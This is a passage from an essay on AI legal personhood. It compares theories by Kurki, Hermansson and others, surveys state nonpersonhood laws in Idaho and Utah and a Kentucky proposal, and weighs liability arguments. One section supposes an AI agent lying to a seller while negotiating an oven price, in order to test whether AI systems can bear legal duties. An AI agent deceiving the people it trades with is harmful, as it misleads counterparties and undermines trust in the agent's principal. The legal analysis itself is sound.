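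The gap matters little to someone designing a legal status for AI, who has to decide separately whether the AI can own money, make contracts or be liable for crimes. It matters much more to a judge who has to apply a statute about "persons" to an AI with about half of the incidents. Kurki's examples suggest that ownership weighs heavily. The AI in the bank's subsidiary can make contracts and manage assets, but he denies that it is a person because the bank owns the business and can revoke the arrangement. A weighted list allows for this, but he does not give the weights.

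Hermansson argues that some incidents are necessary. He agrees with Kurki that having rights is different from being a person. Under Swedish law, for example, a company can have some rights and duties before it is registered and becomes a legal person. But he cannot find any legal person that lacks standing altogether, and in Swedish law all persons can also own property and hold special rights. Future persons might be different, but he sees little purpose in creating a person whose rights nobody could enforce. He also objects that if personhood is a cluster concept, lawyers cannot infer anything definite from the statement that something is a person.

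Hermansson's alternative has a fixed core, which is what an entity needs to take part in property law, broadly understood. The entity must be able to acquire and transfer property, make agreements, be liable for breaking them or for damaging other people's property, and go to court over any of these matters. Legal persons commonly also have protections of life, criminal responsibility and family rights, but an entity can be a legal person without them.

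The two theories differ on some AI systems. AI Inc. has every element of Hermansson's core, so it would be a person under both. The household robots that nobody may own or shut down would probably be persons under Kurki's theory, but not under Hermansson's if they could not own anything or make contracts. Hermansson's survey of existing persons cannot settle that case, because the robots would be a new kind of entity. His point about enforcement does not settle it either, because public prosecutors could enforce a law against destroying the robots even if no robot appeared in court as a party.

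Kurki has a partial answer to the complaint about inference. A lawyer who knows that someone is a "natural person" (a born human being), or that something is a limited liability company, can infer a great deal about what they can own and whether they can sue. These narrower categories allow the inferences that Hermansson wants "legal person" to allow. But the law has no such category for AI systems, so a legislature that wanted predictable results would have to spell out the legal positions it was granting.

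### Objections to an in-between status

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that the law has to classify each AI system as an object, a fictional person or a non-fictional person, rather than place it on a sliding scale. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can reduce their rights or dissolve them when policy requires. Non-fictional persons, such as human beings, already exist, and the law recognises them. Their basic rights, including life and freedom from slavery, cannot be reduced in the same way. A company therefore cannot progress to the status of a human being by gradually acquiring more rights.

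They judge each possible legal status by coherence, meaning whether the rules of a legal system make sense together. They think it best to leave the AI systems of 2025 as objects, but they tentatively favour recognising some future, more humanlike systems as non-fictional persons. Nobody can legally marry an object or leave it an inheritance, so they ask what courts would do if people wanted to do these things with their companion robots. They expect hybrid statuses to make the law less coherent, and their main example is American slavery, which treated people as persons in some respects and objects in others.

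Slavery produced contradictory law, as Amy's case shows, but its central wrong was that it treated human beings as property. Nobody could wrong an AI without ultimate value in that way. The objection is more convincing for an AI that matters for its own sake. If a robot can suffer, it is hard to justify a status that protects it from theft or damage but lets its owner revoke the protection at will.

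In commercial cases, Alexander and colleagues are closer to Kurki than their three categories suggest. They accept that the law could create fictional persons associated with AI systems, including ones that AI companies control, just as one corporation can control another. The bank's subsidiary would fit this description with or without a board that can cancel trades. They would still not call the AI a person, because in their view an AI system cannot be identical to a fictional person, any more than a river can. So they disagree with Kurki about Bayern's company, because he would give personhood to the AI and they would give it only to the company.

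## Can a legislature make an AI system a legal person, or forbid it?

Many lawyers would find this dispute about Bayern's company pointless, because they think a legislature can make anything a legal person. Gunkel and Wales (2021) take this view of AI in *Debate*. They write that the answer to whether AI systems can be legal persons "is unequivocally 'yes'", since it takes only a decision by a head of state, a legislature or a court. Kurki, who quotes the passage, calls this the Anything-Goes View and remarks that they assert it without argument.

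*Ontology of Legal Personhood* (Banaś, 2025) describes the usual reasoning behind the view that a legislature can decide what counts as a legal person. On this reasoning, something is a legal person because a community with the relevant authority recognises it as one, whatever its own features. A piece of paper is money for a similar reason. The opposing view is that legal personhood must rest on some attribute of the entity, such as sentience or rationality.

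### Sacred rocks and a sip of coffee

Legal systems have already given personality to more than human beings and companies. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador, and sees little doubt that a state could give some kind of personality to an AI system. Siltala makes the same argument about sacred objects. A priesthood or a guardian can speak for an idol, a holy book or a rock, and he sees "no inherent objection" to such an arrangement.

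Kurki replies that there must be some limit. He asks whether a legislature could make a legal person of the sip of coffee he took while writing, at 5.35 pm on 26 June 2022. It is hard to understand what such a law would mean.

Smith's definition helps to explain why. A bare declaration that the sip is a person gives it no rights or duties, so under his definition the sip does not become a person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, but according to Liebman, the government never released any documents to substantiate the grant. If the announcement gave Sophia no rights or duties, it did not make the robot a person either.

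A legislature could order everyone to treat a sip of coffee with respect. Under the interest theory, people would then have a duty, but they would not owe it to the sip, because nothing can be good or bad for it. Kurki similarly holds that an entity needs interests to be a passive legal person, and must also be capable of rational action to be an active one.

One objection comes from legal positivism, the theory that whether a law exists depends on social facts, such as its enactment, and not on its merits. According to this objection, if a legislature validly enacts that a rock is a person, then the rock is a person. Kurki answers that an enactment can be valid and still leave open how it should be explained. For example, corporations exist because of legal decisions, but some scholars argue that they are reducible to the human beings involved. Likewise, a law about a sacred rock may give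 the rock's priests real duties without making the rock a person, because the rock has no soul or will for the priests to interpret.

This is a good answer to the claim that positivism settles the matter, but it may prove less than Kurki wants. He accepts that someone describing the priests' duties may have to assume that the rock has a will, even if an outside theorist would deny it. A positivist can reply that only the first description matters in court. If the rock's guardian can sue a trespasser and collect damages for the rock, the trespasser has to pay whether or not the theorist thinks the rock has a will.

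Kurki's limit also does little to exclude AI. He thinks the possible legal persons are mainly sentient beings and groups that can act together, and that AI systems are a possible third case. He accepts that AI Inc., which has no ultimate value, can be the creditor of Elisabeth's $5,000. A legislature could therefore make an AI a legal person, on his view as well as Gunkel and Wales's, by allowing it to own money, make contracts and be liable for breaking them. It would have more trouble protecting an AI for its own sake, because no statute can give a system the ability to suffer.

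### The measures in four states

Idaho passed the first nonpersonhood statute in 2022. Under it, AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, had to replace her first draft because it referred to "animals" rather than "nonhuman animals", which could have covered human beings, and had no exception for companies. The final text preserves the status of corporations, municipalities and other entities that Idaho law recognised before July 1, 2022.

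Under Utah's more detailed 2024 statute, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" any of eleven categories, including AI, land, weather and astronomical objects. Unlike Idaho's statute, it defines legal personhood, as "the legal rights and obligations of an individual" or those of a person other than an individual, such as a company. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which had represented Tommy the chimpanzee, challenged the statute in January 2025. A trial court dismissed the case that May, ruling that the dispute was not suitable for a court to decide.

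The debates were mostly about animals and the environment. Nichols's main example involving machines was a planned robot brothel in Texas, where she said people had been preparing to give the robots workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had suggested this, and Houston's city council had banned the business.

A 2023 North Dakota bill would have denied personhood "or any right personhood entails" to AI, animals, corporations, and governmental entities. Before passing the bill, legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws.

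The Kentucky proposal deals more directly with AI. James reported in September that Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person or a shield from criminal liability (*Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). The second aim is to prevent people from escaping responsibility for a crime because they used AI to carry it out (Buczek, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, 2026). The legislature had already adjourned on April 15 (West Kentucky Star, *Gaming, grooming and impaired driving among new laws in Kentucky*, 2026), so the bill would normally have to wait for the 2027 session.

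In Idaho and Utah, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the bans, and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. Liebman connects the laws to conservative resistance to extending personhood. He leaves open whether the politics of AI will divide in the same way, and the Kentucky proposal suggests that they may not, since Camuel is a Democrat.

A ban like Utah's covers the state legislature as well as courts, agencies and local governments, but a later legislature can normally repeal or amend an ordinary statute. So the ban's main effect is to stop judges and city councils from recognising AI systems as persons on their own initiative. Some opponents of AI personhood worry about such recognition. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some form of AI personhood to arrive eventually because law develops by analogy, and he thinks advocates could build on existing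 cases about corporations and intelligent animals.

### Do the bans contradict both theories?

Liebman argues that the two statutes fit neither the Orthodox View nor the Bundle Theory. Both states have animal cruelty laws, which he regards as giving animals rights, so under Smith's definition animals in those states are already legal persons despite the bans.

His argument is weaker for AI, which, as he concedes, has no legal rights. He relies on Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the status of companies that AI systems run. But the ban has an exception that preserves companies, and a company run by an AI is still a company. The two conflict only if Kurki is right that the AI in Bayern's ownerless company is itself the legal person.

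The animal cases show that the legislators were not using Smith's definition, but they don't show that the legislators were confused. Senator Michael Kennedy of Utah said the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without giving it "rights to be a person". Liebman rightly cites this as a clash with the Orthodox View, but Kennedy's distinction is close to Kurki's distinction between a legal subject and a legal person.

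Utah's definition can also be read this way. "The legal rights and obligations of an individual" could mean the whole set, or most of it. A dog's right not to be tortured would then not make the dog a person. Liebman thinks the definition seems to adopt the Orthodox View. Both readings fit the text, but Kennedy's has the advantage of making the ban consistent with Utah's cruelty laws.

Liebman then asks what a ban on personhood would forbid under the Bundle Theory, and finds three possibilities:

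- It could forbid giving an AI or an animal *any* incident of personhood. But animals already have some protection of their lives, and in Utah a pet can be the beneficiary of a trust.
- It could forbid giving them *all* the incidents. That would leave almost everything open, since infants are persons without having all of them.
- It could forbid giving them *enough* incidents to make them persons. Nobody knows how many that is, so Liebman calls the statutes "hopelessly vague".

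The last reading is the most natural, but "hopelessly" seems too strong, because a vague law can still have clear applications. If a Utah city tried to give an AI every legal position that a company has, it would plainly break the ban, whereas a rule requiring owners to keep a sentient robot supplied with power would not. The hard cases are in between, such as an AI that has its own funds and can be sued but belongs to a bank. Kurki sets no clear threshold, so a judge would find this case very difficult. Idaho's judges would have even less to go on, because their statute contains no definition. The statute is in a chapter on parties to lawsuits, which might support reading it as a ban on letting AI systems sue.

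Liebman also considers whether "person" in these laws could mean "human being". He objects that this only lists the members of the category and does not explain what the status is. A simpler problem is that companies remain legal persons in both states.

### Can an AI have duties without becoming a person?

Suppose that Utah now passes a law forbidding AI agents to deceive the people they trade with. When Maria's agent negotiates the price of an oven, it has its own legal duty not to lie to the seller. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, which need not involve giving them any rights. Smith's inference turns this into a puzzle:

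1. Utah's government may not grant legal personhood to AI.
2. The new law imposes a legal duty on AI agents.
3. To impose a legal duty is to confer legal personality.
4. The new law therefore does what the ban forbids.

The sponsors wanted to prevent AI systems from having the rights of human beings, but their ban would end up protecting AI systems from obligations. Liebman similarly asks whether a city could tax AI as long as it gave AI no rights.

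One response is to deny that the duty belongs to the agent. If Maria or the developer pays whenever the agent lies, the law may just be regulating them indirectly, as a law making a tree liable for falling branches would regulate the tree's owner. That will often be the best description, but it gives up the idea that AI agents have duties themselves.

A defender of Smith could instead say that the agent is a person in Smith's sense but not in Utah's, because the statute refers to rights *and* obligations and the agent has only an obligation. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that a judge cannot use Smith's definition to determine what the ban forbids.

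The Bundle Theory avoids the puzzle by rejecting the third step. An agent with a single duty is only a legal subject, as Amy was.

| What the law provides | Smith's formula | Bundle Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Maria must prevent her agent from lying | The agent is not a person | The agent is not a person |
| The agent itself must not lie, and a court can have it switched off | Person | Legal subject only |
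| The agent must also pay compensation from its own funds and can defend itself in court | Person | Unclear |
| The agent has all the rights and duties of an ownerless company | Person | Person |

The third row is a problem for anyone who wants duties without rights. Liebman points out that liability would probably bring some rights, such as the right to own money and perhaps, in criminal cases, the right to a fair procedure. A legislature can avoid much of this problem by enforcing the duties in other ways, such as requiring developers to build agents that comply.

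### Should AI systems be persons?

Giving AI agents duties and nothing else would make them persons under Smith's definition but not under Kurki's. The policy is the same in both cases, so neither definition can be a reason for or against it. Of the reasons that remain, some are instrumental, meaning that AI personhood would be useful to people, and others appeal to what the AI itself deserves.

The European Parliament made the best-known instrumental proposal in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots. Under that status, the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Experts in AI and robotics criticized the proposal in an open letter in 2018.

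The proposal was meant to address gaps in liability. For example, if a self-driving van delivering Maria's bread injures a pedestrian after learning behaviour that nobody programmed, the pedestrian may struggle to show that Maria, the manufacturer or a programmer was at fault. If the van were a legal person, the pedestrian could sue it.

Chesterman replies that this could widen the gap. The manufacturer could argue that the van should pay, which would be "an empty formality" if the van owned nothing. He prefers strict duties of oversight, traceable code and mandatory financial security for potential harms. He also doesn't think commerce requires AI persons, since the law already treats electronic agents as tools. He concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should.

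A supporter of electronic persons could answer the point about money by proposing that every van be insured. But a legislature could just as easily require Maria to insure the van, and the pedestrian would receive the same compensation without the van becoming a person. The argument from liability is more convincing when there is no owner to insure or sue, as in Bayern's company. Even then, it only supports requiring a fund to pay victims, and a company can already hold one.

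The case based on what an AI deserves is different, because insurance could not replace legal protection for a being that suffers. Liebman writes that supporters argue there is at least a non-negligible chance that AI systems will soon be conscious or sentient. Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour personhood for some future systems for reasons beyond convenience.

Chesterman objects that people are easily misled by machines that behave socially, an error that the legal scholar Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart call the "android fallacy". This is a good reason not to infer suffering from a friendly voice, but it does not show that no AI system could suffer. If one could suffer, an unconditional ban like Idaho's would be hard to defend if it were read as denying AI systems every legal protection. On Kennedy's reading of the Utah ban, the state could still pass a Robot Welfare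 Act.

Opponents also worry that someone could create billions of AI systems. Liebman notes that political rights for systems under the control of companies or governments could distort elections. This is a strong argument against giving AI systems the vote but a weaker one against personhood, since companies are persons and do not vote, and a law against tormenting a sentient robot would not allow it to vote either. The public seems to make a similar distinction. In a study that Liebman cites, people were more willing to grant robots access to energy and updates than the right to vote or own property.
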